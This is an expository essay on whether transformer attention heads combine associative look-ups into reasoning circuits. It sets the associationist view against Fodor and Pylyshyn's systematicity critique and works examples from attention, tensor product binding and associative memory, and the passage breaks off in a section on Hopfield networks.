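# Whether attention heads in transformers combine into reasoning circuits: the associationist view and its critics

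## Attention heads, associations and rules

Almost all large language models, which are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, use a design called the transformer. Its attention heads copy information from earlier places in the text to later ones. Each head works rather like a dictionary look-up, which is a kind of association because one item calls up another. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether chains of such look-ups are enough for reasoning, or whether some reasoning needs variables, symbols or programs that associations do not provide. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar objection to an earlier generation of neural networks in 1988, before the transformer existed.

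Chained look-ups and rules over variables can solve the same problem in different ways. Suppose Ann is Bob's mother, Bob is Cy's father, and the question is who Cy's grandmother is. A chain of look-ups first finds Cy's father, Bob, then uses that answer as the key to look up Bob's mother, Ann. A rule over variables states that for any x, y and z, if x is y's mother and y is z's parent, then x is z's grandmother. The solver substitutes Ann, Bob and Cy for x, y and z, notes that a father is a parent, and concludes that Ann is Cy's grandmother.

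Both routes return Ann, and both would still work if the three people had entirely new names, because they look up the relations in the text of the question, not in a memory of Ann's family. A guess that picks the only person the question calls a mother would also work. The answer alone therefore does not distinguish the two routes, but they need different mechanisms. The chain needs something that turns "grandmother" into "father, then mother", and links that carry a relation and a direction. A bare link between Bob and Ann is not enough, because Bob is also linked to Cy, and the chain could just as easily return to Cy, where it started. The rule needs a way to keep x, y and z separate and attach a name to each, which researchers call variable binding.

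### How a transformer looks things up

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation, with six layers in each half of the network and vectors of 512 numbers. Three years later, GPT-3 had 96 layers. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and every forward pass in a given model goes through the same number of layers.

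Each layer adds to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The stream carries information between components but does no processing itself. It is wide enough (hundreds of numbers in small models, tens of thousands in large ones) for many components to write to different parts of it, and what they write stays there until a later component erases it.

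Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer. The heads do the moving between positions. From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what one position needs, the key encodes what another position has, and the value is what travels if they match. Stack the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices Q, K and V, write d for the length of a key, and the whole operation is

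Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two point the same way. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Multiplying by V then averages the values using those weights.

An example with three tokens, Ann, Bob and Cy, shows how an attention head can look up a parent. The example ignores the difference between mothers and fathers and assumes that earlier layers have already written into each position whose parent that person is. The four numbers in each key stand for "is a parent", "of Bob", "of Cy" and "has no child". At Cy's position, the head forms the query (2, 0, 2, 0), which means "parent of Cy". The key length d is 4, so the head divides the scores by √d = 2.

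| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| Bob | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Cy | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

If the values for Ann, Bob and Cy are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the output is (0.114, 0.844, 0.042), which is mostly Bob with a little of Ann and Cy. In a real head, the coordinates don't have such clear meanings. An ordinary dictionary lookup would return only Bob, which is why *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes attention as a "soft dictionary lookup".

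The softness starts to matter when look-ups form a chain. Suppose a head in a later layer builds its own query, "parent of Bob", from what the first head wrote. Interpretability researchers call this composition of heads. A clean query would be (2, 2, 0, 0) and would put a weight of 0.844 on Ann. The actual query is about (2, 1.69, 0.08, 0), which lowers Ann's weight to 0.79. The chain has lost some of the signal after two hops and would lose more after ten, but larger numbers prevent most of this loss. Doubling the first query, for example, raises Bob's weight to 0.98. Training can make a look-up almost as crisp as a dictionary's, so whether attention is "soft" or "discrete" depends partly on the weights a particular network learns.

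Dividing the scores by √d makes the attention weights more even. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more components tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where it is nearly flat and learning stalls, so they scaled the scores down. Their decoder, the half that writes text from left to right, also has a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and its weight to zero.

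An attention head's queries and keys determine where it reads, and its values determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separate, and that the heads in a layer (eight in the original design) run in parallel, each adding its own result to the residual stream. Different heads can therefore follow different relations. Raphaël Millière points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that, despite its name, the mechanism was not derived from the psychology of attention.

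The feed-forward layer handles each position by itself:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward layer can also be read as a memory. The first matrix compares x with a list of stored patterns, the max function sets the scores of those that do not match to zero, and the second matrix adds a stored vector for each one that does. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed this reading, noting that the formula differs from an explicit key-value memory only in lacking the softmax. Unlike an attention head, which looks things up in the prompt, a feed-forward layer looks up what training has stored in its weights. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised case in which the network recognises Michael Jordan at the token "Jordan" and the layer's weights then add facts about him to the stream. The same layer can also combine features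 into new ones.

A key for looking up family facts must specify both a person and a relation, because Bob has a father as well as a mother. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction that adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector and passes the sum through a feed-forward layer. If the layer's width is three times the number of subjects multiplied by the number of possible answers, the correct answer scores 4 and each wrong answer scores 1, for every fact in the table. An associative memory can therefore perform a single relational look-up. It remains open how a network selects look-ups, chains them and keeps them from interfering with one another.

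### Interventions and written steps

Since the right answer can come from a rule, a chain or a guess, researchers intervene on the network. They change an activation, a value computed inside the network during a forward pass, and record how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, while patching replaces it with the contribution the same component made on another input. For the grandmother problem, one would run the model on a second prompt in which Dot is Bob's mother, save the output of the head being tested, and insert it into a run on the original prompt. If the answer changes from Ann to Dot, the head's output carries the identity of Bob's mother and later layers use it. If the answer stays the same, the head may contribute nothing, or other heads may perform the same function. Elhage and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which researchers record where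 every head reads in one run and hold those patterns fixed in another, so that only what the heads copy can vary. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use causal evidence of this kind to ask what language models represent and compute. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and researchers usually rely on interventions to argue that one exists.

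In chain of thought, a transformer writes out intermediate steps, and each token it produces becomes input for later tokens. If it writes "Cy's father is Bob" before it answers, the next forward pass can look up that first hop like any fact in the question. The model can then apply more layers of computation to the problem. Writing the step also makes the intermediate result discrete, so what was 0.84 Bob inside the network becomes the whole token "Bob". Success with written steps is therefore weaker evidence about what heads can do in one forward pass. Some prompts also add explicit structure. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) examines a method that tags the facts and rules of a logic problem as variables and adds symbols such as arrows. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, those symbols drew much less attention than words like "Gary"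 and "round", although some heads' attention patterns did follow the reasoning operators.

### Four senses of associationism

"Associationism" is a loose term. John Locke, who coined the phrase "association of ideas" in 1700, used it for connections that come from chance or custom, which he considered failures of reason. By 1749 David Hartley was trying to derive the whole of psychology from association. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* therefore treats associationism as a research programme rather than a single theory.

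Eric Mandelbaum and Raphaël Millière, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, which they revised in July 2025, separate four claims that people often run together:

- As a theory of learning, associationism holds that a creature acquires what it knows by picking up regularities in its experience, classically by slow strengthening of links.
- As a theory of mental structure, it holds that the mind stores bare links. Someone with the link salt/pepper tends to think of pepper on thinking of salt, and the link asserts nothing about either.
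- As a theory of transitions, it holds that one thought follows another because of such links, and not because of the thoughts' logical form.
- As a theory of implementation, it holds that the underlying machinery is a network of weighted connections.

These are independent claims, and a theorist can hold any of them without the others.

Neither how a transformer is implemented nor how it learns settles whether it reasons by association or by rules. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) observes that associationism about implementation is trivially true of any neural network, and a network of weighted connections can implement a classical computer. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) makes a good case that deep learning vindicates associationists about learning, since a single gradual, error-driven procedure trains systems for language, images and games. Rothschild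 adds, "What associationist training produces, however, is not itself associationist." A slow associative process could in principle build a machine that follows rules.

The claim that attention heads form reasoning circuits is here a claim about transitions, meaning what carries the network from "Bob is Cy's father" and "Ann is Bob's mother" to "Ann". It also involves structure, because a transition can depend on logical form only if the representations have one. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss a demanding standard from Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, under which a step counts as inference only if the representations have language-like parts, a rule in the architecture applies to them because of how those parts fit together, and nothing else intervenes to cause the step. The rule need not be a good one, and the system need not follow it often.

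Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a transition was an inference or an association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a thinker who draws the same inference so many times that the premises come to trigger the conclusion directly. The output stays the same, but the process behind it has changed. The same could happen in a language model trained on thousands of mentions of a famous family.

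Attention also fits the old categories badly. Classical associative transitions are specific to their contents: salt leads to pepper because of past experience with salt and pepper, and that experience doesn't carry over to other pairs. A rule of logic works the same way whatever its subject. Nicholas Shea, as the same entry reports, argues that one kind of learning system also computes without regard to content, because it compares a new situation with every stored episode by the same procedure, whatever the episodes contain. Attention does much the same. The dot product in the worked example would be computed the same way for Dot, Eve and Flo. But the comparison depends on similarity between vectors, not on an arrangement of parts (the entry makes the same reservation about Shea's example), so a head is more general than Locke's associations and less structured than a rule of inference.

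### The two views and the ground between them

The associationist view of transformers is that they reason by chaining associative look-ups, with no other kind of mechanism. The weak form is that real models solve some relational problems, perhaps including the grandmother problem, with attention heads that use the output of other heads. The strong form is that transformers use look-ups for every relational rule they follow, and that enough look-ups of the right sort would suffice for any such rule.

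The discrete-structure view is that some reasoning needs variables, symbols or programs, which associations alone do not provide. The weak form leaves open where this structure comes from. Training might produce it inside the network, or the model might write it out or hand the problem to a separate program. The strong form is that engineers must build it in. According to *Language and Thought* (2025), many scientists and philosophers once held that neural networks would need an added classical architecture to reach human-level reasoning.

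That strong form has weakened over the past decade. Rothschild cites chess, Go and Olympiad mathematics and speaks of the near-collapse of the argument that associative mechanisms are too weak. These results are impressive, but they don't prove the strong associationist right. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, paired its networks with a conventional search algorithm, and language models usually work through hard mathematics in long written steps, so neither is a clean test of look-ups by themselves.

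An intermediate position holds that associations can build discrete structure. A network learns by association and consists of associations, but some of them together function as variables. *Attention as Binding* (2025) develops a version in which keys act like roles and values like fillers, so that attending to "parent of Cy" and retrieving "Bob" approximates reading a variable. This symbolic behaviour breaks down when roles and fillers are not kept distinct or a head spreads its weight over too many positions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend a related idea, that a model can stop relying on memorised facts and acquire a compact circuit that connects them, while messier mechanisms continue to operate alongside it. Someone who takes the intermediate position can accept the weak form of both views but must reject the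 claim that association and structure exclude each other.

Many researchers whose results are cited in support of one side do not use that side's label. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer networks of attention heads amount to look-up tables, and that two-layer ones become "much more like a computer program running an algorithm". An associationist can emphasise the simple components in that finding and a critic the program they form, but Elhage and colleagues were writing about reverse engineering and took no position on associationism. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the wider public argument as one between human-like capacities and shallow pattern matching. That is a different dispute, since a chain of look-ups might be perfectly good reasoning.

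Gottlieb and colleagues are the hardest to place because the mechanism they describe is the associationist's, but they deny that it amounts to reasoning. They argue that if language models think at all, every transition they make is associative, and conclude that the models do not infer. Their evidence is that reasons do not directly change what follows what in a model, and that only further training, which they liken to conditioning, does. They concede that conversation is the tricky case, but it is trickier than they allow. A model told in the prompt that Bob's mother is really Dot can change its answer at once, with no retraining. They would reply that this is not a rational change, but to support that they need an account of what happened inside the network between the correction and the new answer, which their behavioural test does not supply.

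## The argument that associations cannot carry structured thought

In 1988, long before the transformer, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* challenged connectionists, who explain the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted links, to account for what happens between premise and conclusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn held what they called the Classical view, that the mind works on symbols much as a conventional computer does. Both camps agreed that mental states represent the world, but they disagreed about how those states relate to each other. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, nodes in a network can only excite or inhibit one another, while in a symbol system one representation can also be part of another.

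They illustrate this with the inference from "A and B" to "A". Their toy network has a node labelled "A&B" with a link to a node labelled "A", so exciting the first excites the second. Their toy symbol machine writes "P" whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on its tape. The machine can therefore also get from "C&D" to "C" without any change, while the network needs two more nodes and another link. The network's labels only help whoever reads the diagram, since the network would go through the same states if the labels were swapped.

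### From premises to a dilemma

With one later addition, the case against associations runs like this:

1. Thoughts predicate. Thinking that a toucan is green attributes a colour to the bird, and the thought can be false.
2. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. Thought is productive. People have a finite stock of concepts but can in principle think indefinitely many thoughts.
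4. Representations with parts, and processes that respond to how the parts fit together, explain all of this. Links between representations without parts do not.
5. So the mind is not, at the level of thought, a network of associations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the added premise, about predication, to a book Fodor published in 2003. The association between "green" and "toucan", like the one between "salt" and "pepper", is not a claim that could be true or false.

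Productivity is the easiest premise to resist, because human thoughts have only ever been finite in length. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people can hardly parse "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people have no trouble with the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also nests clauses several levels deep. They added that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can be given more tape without changing its program, whereas giving a network more memory means adding units and so rewiring it. This objection applies only partly to a transformer, which can read a longer prompt without any change to its weights.

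Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to rest their case on systematicity, which needs no appeal to infinity. A tourist with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. This never happens to native speakers, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that animals are systematic too: a creature that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can learn to pick the reverse. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, restate the argument and are more careful about this step. Nobody can ask an animal or a baby what it is thinking, so the argument about them has to rest on what they can learn.

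A connectionist might try to build the structure into the features, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}, which differs from the set for "Mary loves John". But this encoding can fail when it has to represent two facts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" produces the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because Mary-object doesn't specify whether someone loves her or hates her. Finer features such as John-as-lover-of-Mary would fix this case, but the network would soon need about as many features as there are sentences. The problem of variable binding also returns, because John-subject has nothing in common with John-object except the spelling, so a network that has one need not have the other.

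Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that one can build a Turing machine out of a network and give it any symbols one likes, so they did not claim that networks are incapable of structured thought. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma for connectionists as two conditionals. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, meaning a system of mental symbols with a grammar, it is not an alternative to one. *Connectionism and the language of thought* calls the first outcome "mere associationism", but argues that the dilemma rests on a misunderstanding.

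A connectionist psychologist in 1988 wanted to replace the Classical theory, so merely implementing it was a defeat. Someone who wants to know how a transformer reasons has no stake in replacing that theory. If training turns out to build a symbol system from attention heads, that would be a discovery about transformers and would support the weak form of the discrete-structure view.

### Rules for items never seen

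The psychologist Gary Marcus turned the objection into a claim that could be tested on a particular network. His target was the multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers trained by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. *The Algebraic Mind Meets the Neural World*, by Stafiniak and Claude (Anthropic's language model), stresses that he did not object to neural networks in general. Marcus argued that multilayer perceptrons generalise well near their training examples and badly elsewhere, while people apply some rules to anything.

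The best-known evidence comes from babies. In an experiment published in 1999, Marcus and colleagues had seven-month-olds listen for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" from an artificial language. The sentences followed either the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", or the pattern ABB, as in "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The babies then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, and they distinguished those with the familiar pattern from those with the other one. Links between particular syllables could not have helped, because none of the old syllables appeared again. The relation between positions carried over. In ABA, the third syllable is the same as the first, whatever the first is.

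Marcus also had a mathematical reason why a perceptron would fail such a test. Suppose a network learns to copy strings of four binary digits, and every training string ends in 0. Backpropagation changes the weight from input unit i to hidden unit h by

Δw = η · δₕ · xᵢ

where η is the learning rate, δₕ is the error signal at the hidden unit and xᵢ is the activity of the input unit. The fourth input is always 0, so the product is always 0 and the weights leading out of that unit never move. The fourth output unit, meanwhile, has only ever learned to produce 0. Given 1111, the trained network answers 1110. More layers or more training would not help, since neither alters the equation. An earlier network, Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the English past tense, failed in a similar and funnier way. People will add -ed to any verb, even "ploamph", but when the network met the made-up verb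 "smairf", it produced "sprurice".

The proof is sound for the networks Marcus had in mind but applies only partly to transformers. A transformer uses the same query, key and value matrices at every position, so what it learns about copying a 1 from the first position is also available at the fourth. The proof still applies to a token that never occurred in training, because that token's vector still has its random starting values.

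The comparison with babies is also uneven. The copying data are consistent with 1110, since the rule could have been "copy three digits, then write 0", and a person who answers 1111 brings a preference for the simpler rule. The babies had heard seven months of speech and perhaps had an inborn sensitivity to repetition, whereas the perceptron started from random weights. The experiment is good evidence that babies can apply a relation to new items, but it can't show that a network would never gain the same ability with enough experience.

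Marcus's solution was a set of registers, each storing the current value of one variable. An operation on a register works the same way whatever the register contains.

### Binding roles to fillers

Before Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper came out, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had a method for building something like registers out of ordinary network activity. The method gives every role a vector as well as every filler, multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector, and adds up the results. Smolensky described it briefly in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and fully in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

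In "Ann sees Bob", for example, let Ann be the vector (1, 2) and Bob (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3), but "Bob sees Ann" gives the same result, so the sum doesn't show who sees whom. Now let the role of seer be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of being seen (0.8, −0.6). The outer product of a filler and a role is a matrix in which each entry is one number from the filler times one from the role.

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
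|---|---|---|
| Ann as seer | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Bob as seen | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum: "Ann sees Bob" | 3.0, −1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| "Bob sees Ann", built the same way | 2.6, 1.8 | 2.2, −0.4 |

Multiplying the matrix for "Ann sees Bob" by the seer vector shows who does the seeing. The top row gives 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1, and the bottom row gives 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), the vector for Ann. Multiplying by the other role vector gives (3, 1), the vector for Bob. For "Bob sees Ann", the first multiplication gives Bob and the second gives Ann.

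Recovery is exact here because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If they overlapped, retrieving the seer would give Ann plus a fraction of Bob. Two dimensions allow only two such roles, so the example leaves out the verb "sees", which would need a third role and a third dimension. Size becomes a problem with nesting. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have 10, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers, and a filler nested three roles deep takes 100,000. Marcus thought tensor products were the most principled proposal of their kind but worried about this growth.

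Tensors can also support inference. Smolensky showed how to write the rule "if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z" as a series of multiplications on a tensor that holds all the known facts. Stafiniak and Claude report that a procedure of this kind answered questions perfectly in almost every category of bAbI, a set of simple stories with questions about where people and things are. This proves that vectors can carry structured inference, but Smolensky programmed the procedure by hand, so it remains open whether a network would learn to use them that way.

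Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected the proposal in 1990 on two grounds. First, a symbol machine that writes "Ann sees Bob" has to write "Ann", and that word can then affect what the machine does next. The tensor has no separate part for "Ann". The 3.0 in its corner, for example, is the sum of 0.6 from Ann and 2.4 from Bob. If "Ann" isn't there, they argued, it can't cause the next step. Second, they argued that a theory of the mind has to explain why there are no minds that can represent "Ann sees Bob" but not "Bob sees Ann". Showing that a network could represent both isn't enough, because one could just as easily wire up a network that represents only the first.

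The worked example largely answers the complaint about causes. If Dot, at (2, 5), replaces Ann and the matrix is rebuilt, the same multiplication by the seer vector returns (2, 5). Any later unit that uses this multiplication therefore responds to whoever fills the role, including people it has not processed before. This does not require Ann to occupy a separate part of the matrix. The tensor keeps role and filler independent, which Porot and Mandelbaum count among six typical marks of a language of thought.

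The objection that associations do not guarantee systematicity is better, but it also applies to symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn derive "the girl loves John" from a rule that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, together with the assumption that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. A grammar with one list of words for subjects and a different list for objects would be just as Classical, and its user could think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. To explain systematicity, both accounts need the extra assumption that everything that can fill one role can fill the other.

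Nobody won the exchange. *On being systematically connectionist*, a review of the first years of replies, reported no known case of a major Classicist conceding in print. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* concluded that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still held that Smolensky's solution did not work, and described its vectors as encoding "Classical trees". That description brings Smolensky's tensor product closer to the other side of the dilemma, where a network succeeds only by implementing symbols.

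### Systematicity from practice

If an extra assumption is needed, a trained network has to get it from its training or its design, and design alone does not seem to be enough. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) defend neural networks as models of the mind but grant that newer architectures trained on perfectly systematic data still do not reliably generalise systematically.

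Brenden Lake, one of that paper's authors, had proposed a remedy with Marco Baroni in 2023. Ordinary training fits one function to one set of examples. Lake and Baroni instead trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with a few examples to study and some new instructions to carry out. In one such language "dax" might mean a red dot and "fep" might mean "three times", while in the next language both words mean something else. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the network practises learning itself. In Griffiths and colleagues' notation it computes

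f_θ(x, Dₖ)

where x is the new instruction, Dₖ is the set of study examples for language k, and θ stands for the weights, which stay the same across languages. Since "dax" keeps changing its meaning, the weights can't store it. The network has to pick the meaning up from the examples and hold it in its activations for as long as the language lasts. That is much closer to giving a variable a value than to strengthening a link.

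Millière and Buckner report that the trained network matched human accuracy on instructions it had not seen and also made human-like mistakes. They also describe the critics' objections that the network fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned, is sensitive to which label goes with which meaning, and can't handle more repetitions than its practice languages contained. A network that can apply "three times" but fails on a larger number has not learned repetition as Marcus would define it. Lake and Baroni's defenders can answer that people aren't perfectly systematic either, and that a model of people should share their errors. This answer is fair if the question is about human psychology, but weaker if the question is whether a network has acquired a rule, because human-like mistakes don't explain why it fails just outside its practice set.

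Tests of ordinary transformers show a similar limit. Millière and Buckner distinguish lexical generalisation, which puts known words into known structures, from structural generalisation, which builds structures absent from the training data. On artificial benchmarks, standard transformers are almost perfect at lexical generalisation but, in work from 2022, failed almost completely at structural generalisation. For instance, a network trained on sentences in which prepositional phrases modified only objects could not handle one that modified a subject. A 2024 study traced part of this failure to quirks in how the benchmark wrote its answers, such as accidental links between a structure and its place in the sequence. When the researchers removed these quirks without changing the meaning, standard transformers did much better. The near-total failure was therefore partly an artefact of the benchmark,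 though the improved results still fall short of a rule that holds everywhere.

Large language models look more productive than any of these small networks. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found in no sentence in its training set. But a count of new sentences can't settle whether the novelty has a limit, which a reader of Fodor and Pylyshyn would want to know.

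### Implementing symbols or approximating them

If a network behaves systematically, Fodor and Pylyshyn would call it an implementation of a symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues prefer to say that it approximates one, and they explain the difference with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level describes its physical parts. In the grandmother problem, the rule over x, y and z could correctly describe the network at the computational level even if its algorithm were a chain of look-ups.

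Griffiths and colleagues think symbols belong at the computational level. At the algorithmic level, they argue, the old evidence for symbols is no longer convincing, because networks now show the compositional and productive behaviour that once seemed to require symbols. They concede that networks show this behaviour only after training on material that symbol systems generated, such as language, code and mathematics, and that small changes of spelling or tone can still disrupt a model's answers. They also allow that a better understanding of the networks might reveal symbol systems inside them.

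That last concession deserves more weight than they give it. They argue that because networks show the same behaviour, the behaviour is no evidence of symbols. This follows only if the networks have no symbols at the algorithmic level, which is the point in dispute. Only evidence about the networks' internal workings could settle that, not behaviour they share with humans.

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, uses evidence of that kind to argue that both traditions were partly right. Many functions in a network are smooth in the middle of their range and nearly flat at the ends, so a unit can respond gradually or act like an on/off switch, depending on its input. Boleda calls a mechanism near-symbolic if a small part of the network is causally involved in handling a single linguistic construct. In one pre-transformer translation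 network, changing the activity of a single unit changed the Spanish for "the interested parties" from *las partes interesadas* to *los partidos interesados*. The noun, article and adjective all switched gender together, and the result was still correct Spanish, though it now referred to political parties.

This case is striking, but a switch for gender is much simpler than a rule with variables. Boleda's definition, which Boleda admits is fuzzy, would count a single dedicated unit as near-symbolic even if it performed no binding. By one detailed count that Boleda cites, about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated properties. Boleda also accepts a reviewer's point that nobody has yet shown such mechanisms scaling up to general rules or logical inference, and responds by citing some early findings of components that a model reuses across tasks.

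Millière and Buckner come closer to addressing the binding problem. They cite transformers trained on artificial data that learned to use their vector space as addressable memory, and language models that tie an entity to its attribute by adding the same abstract label to both. They conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with hidden compositional structure, but leave open whether this amounts to a Classical architecture.

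Defenders of the language of thought have also made concessions. Porot and Mandelbaum acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for productivity, because every actual mind has limited time and memory. They say that current defenders treat the theory as a working hypothesis among rivals, and that many defenders, including Fodor, allowed for other kinds of representation alongside mental sentences. They also expect the six properties of a language of thought to come in clusters, with some systems showing only a few. A transformer could then have role-filler independence but lack logical operators, and whether it implements a language of thought would have no yes-or-no answer. This makes the 1988 dilemma much weaker, because it depends on the assumption that a network either has the structure or does not.

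Rothschild, who defends associationism about learning, quotes Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that connectionism treats learning as "a sort of statistical modeling". Rothschild thinks the charge was accurate, but that statistical modelling turned out to be far more powerful than they supposed. Rothschild also admits some limits. General-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies without special scaffolding. The transformer's attention heads impose a good deal of structure on what the network can learn, and no classical associationist envisaged anything like them. The success of one learning method in many domains also does not rule out inborn, domain-specific biases.

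Rothschild's most important remark here is that what associationist training produces is "not itself associationist". Rothschild bases this on the behaviour of trained models, which looks more like reasoning than like conditioning. An opponent could reply that a long enough chain of look-ups would look like reasoning too. Still, the remark means that a critic can accept everything Rothschild says about learning without giving up any claim about variables. It also means that an associationist about transitions can't cite the success of deep learning as an argument, and has to show that the look-ups inside a trained network produce this behaviour.

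## Attention as an associative memory

An associationist who wants to explain a transformer's answers by look-ups first has to say what a look-up inside a network is, and how many associations a network can hold before they interfere with one another. The mathematics is older than the transformer, and a small case is easy to work by hand.

### Storing pairs in a matrix

Suppose a network has to store the capitals of France, Japan and Kenya. Give each country a key of three numbers: (1, 0, 0) for France, (0, 1, 0) for Japan and (0, 0, 1) for Kenya. Give each capital a value of four numbers, with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere, in the order Paris, Tokyo, Nairobi, Lima. The memory is the sum of the outer products of each value with its key, the same operation as in Smolensky's tensor product:

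W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Multiplying W by a key reads the memory. For the key of country j, the result is

Wkⱼ = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · kⱼ)

so each stored value comes back in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the key in the question. The three keys have length 1 and are at right angles, so Japan's key overlaps fully with itself and not at all with the others. The result is (0, 1, 0, 0), which is exactly Tokyo.

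Now add Peru and Lima. Three dimensions have no room for a fourth direction at right angles to the other three, so Peru's key has to overlap with something. Let it be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Reading the enlarged memory gives these results:

| Key | Paris | Tokyo | Nairobi | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Peru | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

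Only Kenya's answer is still exact, but the largest number in each row picks out the right capital, so a network that only has to choose a capital chooses correctly. However, stronger pairs can override weaker ones if training stores some pairs more strongly than others. If Peru's pair has a weight of 2, for example, the last column doubles. France then returns 1.2 for Lima and 1 for Paris, so the network wrongly chooses Lima, and it makes the same mistake for Japan.

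The keys in this memory stand for particular items like France, whereas those in Smolensky's tensor product stand for roles, such as "the one who sees", that accept any filler. France's key therefore can't be used to retrieve facts about a country the memory has never stored.

In *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution* (2026), Tomaso Poggio traces these memories to theoretical neuroscience. In 1969 David Willshaw, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and a colleague described a version that uses only zeros and ones, in which a link is on if any stored pair has switched it on. Teuvo Kohonen introduced the matrix above in 1972, and Günther Palm later worked out bounds on its capacity. Poggio published a non-linear version in 1975. John Hopfield's better-known network of 1982 stores each pattern as its own key, so a damaged copy retrieves the whole pattern. A network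 of N units can hold about 0.138N patterns.

### From Hopfield's network to attention

*Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) raised that limit with a network that stores many more patterns than it has neurons. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a continuous-valued version whose update rule is the attention formula.

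A Hopfield network changes its state step by step to lower a quantity called its energy, and the stored patterns sit at or near the low points. Let the columns of a matrix X be the stored patterns x₁ to x_N, and let ξ be the current state. Apart from constants, the energy in the 2020 version is

E(ξ) = ½ξᵀξ − (1/β) log Σ exp(βxᵢᵀξ)

The first term stops ξ from growing without limit, and the second lowers the energy when ξ matches a stored pattern well. The number β sets how much the best match counts relative to the others.

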